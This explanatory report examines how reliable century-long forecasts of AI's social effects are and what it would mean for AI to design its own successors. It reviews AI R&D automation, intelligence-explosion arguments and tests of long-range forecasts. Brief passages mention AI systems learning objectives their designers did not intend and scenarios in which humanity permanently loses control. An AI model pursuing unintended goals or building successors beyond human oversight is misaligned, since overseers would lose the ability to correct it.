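# Forecasting AI's long-run effects on society, and the argument that AI will design and program itself

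## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or answering a medical question. The best-known systems of the mid-2020s are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The same companies also build "agents", which carry out multi-step jobs on a computer by running programs and reading the results. People have long asked how such machines will affect society and whether they will one day build their own successors. The two claims discussed here are short answers to those questions.

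One claim is that forecasts of what AI will do to society over a century are unreliable. Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to change society enormously, while doubting that anyone can now predict the changes better than a crude guess would.

The other claim is that AI systems will eventually design and program AI systems. It is about the machines themselves, and nearly every word in it needs a precise definition before anyone can argue about it.

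### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, stated with a date or a probability so that somebody can check it later. For example, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance on AI systems being able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, which in this case was 24 years. A forecast is "long-range" if its horizon is ten years or more, so this one qualifies. A century-long horizon would be about four times as long.

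Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose dates have passed, because one outcome cannot show that a 50% forecast was wrong. It also helps to know the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before.

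A scenario is a described possible future with no probability attached. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, offers three. In the first, progress stalls while today's systems spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development and people keep setting the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and that the evidence points towards the second scenario. These judgments make the scenarios somewhat more like forecasts, but without a number or a date, nobody could later check whether they were right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about catastrophe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that extreme outcomes deserve study, but that readers should not take them for established forecasts, because many depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

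A forecast may be about what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, or how society will change as a result. The 2023 survey answer covers ability and date, but not whether employers would replace their staff or how people without jobs would live. A working machine changes society through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working form into general use, and diffusion moves only as fast as institutions do. Anthropic gives the example that more intelligence would not let a country hold an election sooner than its constitution allows.

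Some social outcomes would also last much longer than others. Lock-in is a state of society that, once reached, lasts for a very long time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an extreme case, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it.

The claim that forecasts are unreliable is about what society will be like a hundred years ahead, so a good record of predicting what machines can do would not refute it.

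### How companies make an AI system

The core of a current AI system is a neural network. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them in arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Engineers gather data, mostly text and computer code, and write a training program, which they run on thousands of specialised chips. The program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the program gives the network tasks such as programming problems and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more common. Staff test the system's abilities and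 check for unwanted behaviour during and after training.

This sketch leaves a lot out. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists over sixty tasks that make up AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. (O\*NET is a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks.) The tasks include deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and telling colleagues about them. Epoch AI chose not to organise the list by stage of training, partly because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, are done at every stage.

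Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* asks readers to assume that a great deal of AI development reduces to software engineering. If so, a machine that programs well enough can do much of the job. Anthropic distinguishes engineering (writing code, setting up machines, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). It reports that Claude's large remaining gaps in both kinds of work are in choosing goals.

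Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. AI R&D raises capability partly by improving algorithmic efficiency and partly by using more compute.

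The phrase "AI that programs itself" is ambiguous because of how training works. People write the training program, but nobody writes code that enables Claude to translate Portuguese. Training produces that ability by adjusting the model's parameters. In this sense every neural network already "programs itself", and the claim would be true but uninteresting. The interesting version concerns the work that people do, which is deciding what to try, writing the training code, choosing the data and tasks, and judging the result.

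An AI system that took over that part would set up a training process, as human engineers do now, rather than write its successor's behaviour line by line. Sienicki and Sienicki note the concern in safety research that a system can learn objectives that differ from those its designers intended. An AI system designing its successor would face the same problem.

### Four degrees of self-design

AI systems can take over the human part by degrees.

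| Degree | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code to order | Writes and corrects pieces of code on request | Design the system, choose the experiments, fit the pieces together |
| 2. Set research tasks | Carries out a defined piece of research | Choose the questions and judge the answers |
| 3. Supervised design | Leads the design of its successor as a whole | Supervise, correct and approve |
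| 4. Full automation | Does all the work of designing and building its successor | Nothing |

The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

The clearest label for AI that does set research tasks is "automated research intern", from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI says it now has one, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A set task can still leave the AI many decisions. Anthropic describes giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model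 can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but this was still a set task because people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

An AI system's task time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It is unrelated to the forecast horizon. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured task time horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours by early 2026.

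In supervised design, the AI would also choose most of what to try. OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher", which it intends to work under human supervision. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions.

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. At 4 the AI "leads": it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic has adopted the scale, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the result. This figure is easy to misread because the scale rates individual tasks. An AI system could lead a quarter of them while people made every important decision about the next model. When OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, it found that high-level planning was still a minimal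 fraction of that output.

Full automation of AI R&D means that AI systems do all the work of designing and building their successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reaching the top of the scale on even a single piece of work would require the AI to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution and put it into use, with no person involved. Anthropic says it has not reached that level in any of the work it measured. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, likewise finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

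People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for anything from AI writing code on request to fully automated AI development. In an essay, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, but Scientific American's report on that essay describes the process as needing "little human input". Sarma and colleagues apply the term once AI systems begin contributing to their own improvement, and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems. One company can therefore announce that RSI has begun while another says it has not arrived, even if they agree on the facts. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the loosest definitions would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

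From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, with or without people involved. The strongest form of the claim that AI will design and program itself is that this work will be fully automated.

### Self-modification, successors and the intelligence explosion

"Self-improvement" suggests a machine that rewrites itself while it runs, which a system could in principle do by changing its own parameters or the software around them. AI companies are automating a different process, in which the existing system helps build a successor. It helps write the training code and prepare the data, and a new training run then produces a new set of parameters, leaving the old system unchanged. The generation time is how long one round of this process takes, including training and testing the new model.

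The claim that AI will design and program itself leaves open what the "self" is. The forum essay *Four views of AI automation* compares the model, the individual researcher, the AI company and the whole economy, and concludes that the company has the most power over its own acceleration. A model's abilities reach the next model through a company that decides how to use them, so people can still intervene between generations.

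An intelligence explosion is AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI could modify itself or build its successors without causing an explosion, so the claim that one will happen needs a separate argument. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an explosion would follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if some other input runs short. Epoch AI points out that an explosion might start well before full automation, since AI could speed up research a great deal while people still do part of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme explosion scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

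Three more terms keep the arguments about speed apart:

- Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Faster progress alone does not show it, because companies keep adding chips.
- Returns to research effort, written *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates.
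- A mathematical singularity is a point at which a growth model reaches infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues give the name "intelligence explosion" to this, but it is a property of the equations, and nobody need predict an infinite quantity of anything in order to predict a very fast decade.

### A claim without a date

The word "eventually" makes the claim about self-designing AI easy to confirm but impossible to refute, because full automation could always come in a later year. Elon Musk's prediction about his company xAI, by contrast, has a deadline. The Los Angeles Times reports that he said in March 2026 that full automation of model improvement might come by the end of 2026, and not later than 2027. If that hasn't happened by the start of 2028, Musk will have been wrong, but the undated claim could still come true. Anthropic's own timeline of AI development also gives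 no specific year for the step at which AI builds AI, dating it "20XX?".

The undated claim is not yet a forecast. Someone can make it one by adding a date and a probability. Another option is to set earlier milestones, as the researchers in the 2023 survey did. Transformer reports that they put a 50% chance on AI being able to download an open-source language model and train it further, unaided, as soon as 2028. People can also test the reasons behind the claim, for instance by checking whether the share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking.

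The claim is that AI will do the work, which is stronger than claiming that it could. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two, noting that AI might be able to match human researchers at equal cost while people keep their jobs because of regulation or slow adoption. A lasting ban would make the claim false however capable the machines became, so even this claim about technology is partly about society.

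The two claims have to be considered together. If AI systems design their successors, society in the 2120s may depend on machines that no person designed and that arrived at a pace nobody can now calculate, which is a reason to distrust forecasts about that society. But the prediction that AI will design itself is also a long-range forecast if its date is more than ten years away, so the same distrust applies to it. How much it applies depends on whether forecasters predict machines better than they predict societies. The date meant by "eventually" also matters, because full automation in 2120 would have little effect on whether a forecast for 2050 was right.

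## What tests of long-range forecasts have found

How much to distrust a forecast about the 2120s depends partly on how earlier long-range forecasts, in any field, turned out. Good tests are scarce because testing twenty-year forecasts properly means writing the questions, collecting the answers and then waiting twenty years. Most researchers have instead scored old predictions in hindsight.

### Marking old predictions

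In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how much weight to put on forecasts of ten years or more. His main finding was that these exercises teach very little, and he gave seven reasons.

The first is vagueness. Forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count. Another forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. Some old forecasts are precise enough to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up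 from 4.1 billion in 1975.

The second reason is missing data. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000 is fairly precise, but the researchers who checked it found two sources, neither with a figure for 2000, and had to partly guess. The third reason is that forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, so nobody can check their calibration.

Fourth, there is usually no baseline. Anyone can get a high hit rate by predicting things like the world having more than five billion people in ten years, so a hit rate means little until we know how a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have done on the same questions. Fifth, the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since even in the best-known exercises nobody connected with the project seems to have gone back to check the forecasts. Sixth, where one method beat another, the studies were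 rarely designed to show why. Seventh, old forecasts may concern things that are easier or harder to predict than what we want to know now.

Muehlhauser found a few studies that scored large collections of old forecasts. Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), for example, tested what writers in the 1990s had expected of weapons by 2020. Muehlhauser thought all of these studies had many of the same faults.

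Muehlhauser observes that believers in long-range forecasting and sceptics both argue mostly from anecdotes, with believers listing prescient predictions and sceptics listing embarrassing ones. His review is a reason to give both lists little weight. It supports the claim that we don't know how reliable long-range forecasts are, but none of this shows that they are unreliable.

### Technology forecasts for the year 2000

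In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. In an unusually careful test of these forecasts, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale from a remarkable success down to "What were they thinking?".

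*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers everywhere and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. The figure did not exceed about 50% in any of the other eight fields: infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

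Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so it is hard to tell whether 45% is a bad result. It looks bad compared with how confident Kahn and Wiener were. The Brier score is a standard way to compare forecasters' confidence with what happened. For each forecast, let *f* be the probability the forecaster gave and let *x* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of (*f* − *x*)² over all the forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gave all hundred innovations a 90% chance and saw 45 of them arrive would score about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

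Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each item. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which might mean something weaker than expecting 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. Muehlhauser favours the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so each of the hundred likelier innovations should have been above that. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

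Albright attributes the success in computing to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, and forecasters who assumed that this would continue were right. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) similarly found that the costs of technologies were forecastable. They compared a rule in which cost falls exponentially with time and one in which it falls as cumulative production grows, and found that the two performed almost equally well. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, typically by 2.5% a year, so each further year added more error than the one before.

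This is encouraging for forecasts of technologies with long, steady trends, but less so for forecasts about society. The forecast "pervasive business use of computers" was correct about how widely computers would spread as well as about the machines themselves, but it did not cover which jobs would disappear, who would grow rich or how people would spend their evenings.

### Better or worse than guessing?

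*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes that might affect accuracy in a wider collection of technology forecasts. Only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a development too late as too early.

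A sceptic who wants to show that long-range technology forecasts do no better than guessing, or even worse, needs a null model, which is an estimate of how often a random guesser would be right. For a question with two possible answers, the guesser is right half the time. For a forecast that a device will come into use in about 1985, the analyst has to choose the range of years the guesser picks from, and a wider range lowers the guesser's estimated accuracy. Muehlhauser did not find the null model of Fye and colleagues convincing.

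He had the same doubt about *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a follow-up commissioned by his foundation that set out to check at least 400 forecasts. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, and Open Philanthropy published some of the odd verdicts that resulted. A forecaster in 1975 had described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked this wrong by 13 years, because the stations already had them in 1972. A forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no date of first occurrence, but it was still included in the comparison with random guesses. With verdicts like these in the data, it isn't safe to conclude that the forecasts were either better or worse than guessing.

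Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the same foundation, takes a more favourable view. His 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* discusses a scoring he commissioned of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought the results did not support the common belief that long-range prediction is hopeless. That seems a fair reading, but most of Muehlhauser's complaints apply here too. The writers mostly gave no probabilities, there was no baseline to compare their predictions with, and three famous authors are not a random sample of people who made predictions.

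### How quickly accuracy falls at short range

Researchers can also measure how fast accuracy declines over horizons short enough to test quickly, and check whether it is heading toward zero. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting studies since the 1980s, was once pessimistic about long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy quotes a 2015 book in which he and a co-author saw no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. They added that in his own research, experts' accuracy had declined toward chance five years out.

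Muehlhauser looked up the numbers behind that remark and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. On Tetlock's measure, experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years, accounted for roughly 13%. The experts' foresight was therefore limited even at short range. In Tetlock's later tournaments, the best participants, whom he calls superforecasters, did about as well 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline over longer horizons.

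The foundation's staff, who attach probabilities to predictions about their grants, also provide some evidence. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that longer horizons did not hurt their accuracy. But his example of such a prediction is that a grantee will reach some milestone within a year, which is very different from predicting the state of a country in 2050.

### Bombs and borders, 25 years ahead

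The best direct test uses questions that Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his main research. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters had given probabilities, and the questions were precise enough to settle, so the study lacks several of the faults Muehlhauser lists.

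In one set of questions, forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. A second set, which Tetlock used only in 1997, covered 40 possible border changes, either secessions or shifts in a boundary between two states. The researchers wanted moderately difficult questions, so they left out countries like Iceland, which everyone knew would not build a bomb.

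Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, based on their own accounts of their careers and publications. Nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists in borders and secession. The rest served as well-educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 possible border changes happened, including South Sudan's secession and the change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base-rate rule" gives every case the same probability, equal to the frequency with which changes turned out to happen, which no real forecaster could have known in advance.

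| Topic and horizon | Cases where change occurred | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

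At five years, the nuclear specialists tied with the base-rate rule, but at 10 and 25 years they clearly beat both the rule and the generalists. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the tests that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. On border questions, the specialists had no advantage at any horizon, and the forecasters' errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions.

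In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues added a measure of roughly how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. On nuclear questions, specialists' scores fell from 0.98 for 5-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, and generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to about 0.75. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, and in the original study it helped most at 25 years.

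### What this does to the claim of impossibility

Tetlock and colleagues tested the view of "Radical Skeptics", who think long-range forecasting of world politics is futile, against that of "Moderate Meliorists", who expect some things to be predictable and others not. If the nuclear result is sound, the sceptics are wrong that all such forecasting is futile, because people did foresee something 25 years ahead.

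In the border study, generalists and specialists both did better than the base-rate rule, and a score of 0.75 is well above guessing, so the result does not support the sceptics. Specialist knowledge did not help, however. The result suggests that skill depends heavily on the subject, and that credentials are a poor guide to who has it.

Tetlock and colleagues favor an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of their commentators, for why expertise would help in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. He calls it causal regularity. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs certain materials and skills, as well as leaders who think the bomb is worth the sanctions. Someone who knows these conditions can check them country by country. Borders change in many different ways, so knowing about secession in Sudan does not help much with Quebec. On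 this account, expertise helps most where causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. By the same reasoning, most questions about how people will live with AI look more like the border questions, though nobody has tested that.

The study has serious weaknesses, many of them listed in the paper itself. The samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round small risks to zero or 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. They spent only about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and a sceptic can add that the test covered a calm period of history.

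Three countries also account for every nuclear success. The main statistical comparison treats 126 combinations of country, year of asking and horizon as separate observations, but Pakistan in 1988 and Pakistan in 1997 are hardly independent. The significance tests therefore overstate how certain the specialists' lead is. The specialists also gave Iran an average 52% chance of testing a nuclear weapon within 25 years, slightly above the generalists' 46%, and Iran did not test one.

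Tetlock and colleagues tried to find out how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if events had gone differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the specialists would have kept their lead. They would have kept most of it even if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, although in the later reply the researchers thought that wide enough proliferation would eliminate it. The specialists had thought nuclear war less likely than the generalists did, so a war between 1997 and 2007 would have given them a worse Brier score on that question (0.85 against 0.73), and forecasters who do well in quiet decades may therefore be the ones who fail to predict a catastrophe.

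I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, if it is possible at all, has no base rate, and many well-informed people dismiss it. A good record on slow-moving subjects is weak evidence that a forecaster would foresee it.

### From 25 years to a hundred

The forecasts in *The Year 2000* had a horizon of 33 years, and the ones that Tetlock and colleagues could score had at most 25. To estimate errors at longer horizons, they fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. The formula for the expected Brier score at *t* years is 1/(1 + (*t*/α)^−β), where α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5 and β sets how steeply it rises. On this projection, the nuclear specialists would still easily beat someone who always answered 50% at a horizon of 100 years, while the forecasters of borders would do no better than that person at horizons slightly beyond 50 years.

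It would be wrong to treat this as evidence about a whole century, because it consists of three data points and a chosen curve.

Always answering 50% is also easy to beat when most of the events are rare. On forecasts 25 years ahead, the base-rate rule scored 0.10 on the nuclear questions and 0.17 on the border questions, while always answering 50% scored 0.25.

In 1997 Tetlock asked the 34 participants how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The proliferation specialists' average answers were 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%, and the other forecasters' were 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. The specialists have the better score so far, since they gave lower probabilities and no such attack took place by 2022. But the two groups nearly agree about the next 50 and 100 years from 1997, so the specialists' better score doesn't help anyone choose between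 the hundred-year forecasts.

The specialists' answers fit together better. If the risk per period is a constant *f*, the risk over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 5% risk per decade then compounds to 40% over a century, which is what the specialists said. The other forecasters' 13% per decade would compound to about 75%, far above their 42%. Such consistency is a good sign in a forecaster, and the nuclear specialists tended to show it in their other answers too. But it doesn't establish whether the risk will stay constant for a hundred years. The hundred-year question won't be resolved until 2097 unless somebody uses a nuclear weapon before then.

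## How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the field's founders expected far too much too soon, and many forecasters of the early 2020s underestimated its progress. Kahn and Wiener's panel-tested forecasts did best in computing, but this may not mean that AI is easier to forecast than most subjects.

### The early predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 29 years later than they had predicted. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but no machine was close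 to that in 1985.

Critics often cite predictions like these as proof that the field has always claimed human-level AI is just around the corner. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls this unfair, relying on a historical review by his own foundation, Open Philanthropy. The review found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much there was even then. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow jobs. So there was one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which Karnofsky considers little reason to dismiss careful estimates made today.

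In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. This suggests that the recent forecasters had no better method than their predecessors, though it doesn't show that their predictions were wrong.

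A rule in probability theory, due to Laplace, gives a rough estimate of how much decades of failure should lower expectations. Someone who knows only that an attempt has failed *n* years running should put the chance of success within the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If attempts to build human-level AI began in 1956, they had failed for 65 years by 2021, which makes the chance of success by 2036 15/81, or about 19%. Karnofsky describes a more elaborate version that also accounts for the number of researchers and the amount of compute involved. Its central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 1 to 18% for the earlier date. These estimates are only a starting point, because they deliberately leave out what is known about how AI works. They show, however, that 65 years of failure is weak evidence against success in the next few decades.

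### What AI researchers expect

The longest series of forecasts by AI researchers comes from a project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The series includes the 2023 survey with the 2047 date, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey. Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

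| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 survey had put HLMI at 2061, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, and the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. The date would have moved eight years later if human-level AI were always predicted to be twenty years away.

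Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two probably explains much of it, although the organisers also widened the 2023 survey from authors at two publication venues to six. The revisions show that AI researchers changed their minds a great deal, but not whether 2042 is closer to the truth than 2061.

The newest answers date from December 2024, and the organisers published them in September 2026, so they are old for this field. Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got a response rate of about 10%. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that people who choose to work on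 AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by noting that the invitations were vague about the topic and that participants were paid, both of which should limit bias in who replied. In 2023 researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Even a perfectly representative sample would still consist of guesses, and the organisers themselves see little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. They recommend treating them as rough estimates.

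### How the wording changes the answer

In the table, the two dates from the 2024 survey are 56 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

The organisers assign people to questions at random, so the questions must have caused the gap, not a prior difference in views between the two groups. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large. One possibility is that the word "occupation" makes people picture a particular surgeon or teacher, with all the odd parts of the job, while "every task" is too abstract to bring the hard cases to mind. A journalist could truthfully report either that AI researchers expect machines to match people at everything in 2042, or that they expect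 full automation of work in 2098.

The organisers also vary how they ask for forecasts. They ask some respondents for the years by which an event reaches given probabilities, and others for the probability that it happens within a given number of years. AI Impacts found in earlier surveys that the form of the question affects the answers, so it keeps using all the versions.

Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If a researcher gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 35% within fifty, her 50% date is more than fifty years away, and the exact date depends on the shape of the fitted curve. An analyst can then average everyone's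 probabilities for each year or take the middle respondent's date, and the two methods can give different results.

Readers can also misunderstand a question after the experts have answered it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a series of monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists and others for numerical forecasts. One question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The report at first presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* welcomes the institute's correction. The difference is large, because an expert who was sure that the scenario would not happen might still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it had.

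### Forecasts that people can now check

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress. When the institute later scored the forecasts, it found that both groups had underestimated that progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The experts had given this about a 9% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters about 2%. For the outcome on MATH, a test made of competition problems, the two groups had given chances of about 21% and 9% respectively.

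Neither result is strong evidence by itself, and the two are related because the same advances made AI better at both. But both groups underestimated progress, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse than the AI experts. The institute has since said that the median expert on its newer panel also appears to be underestimating progress.

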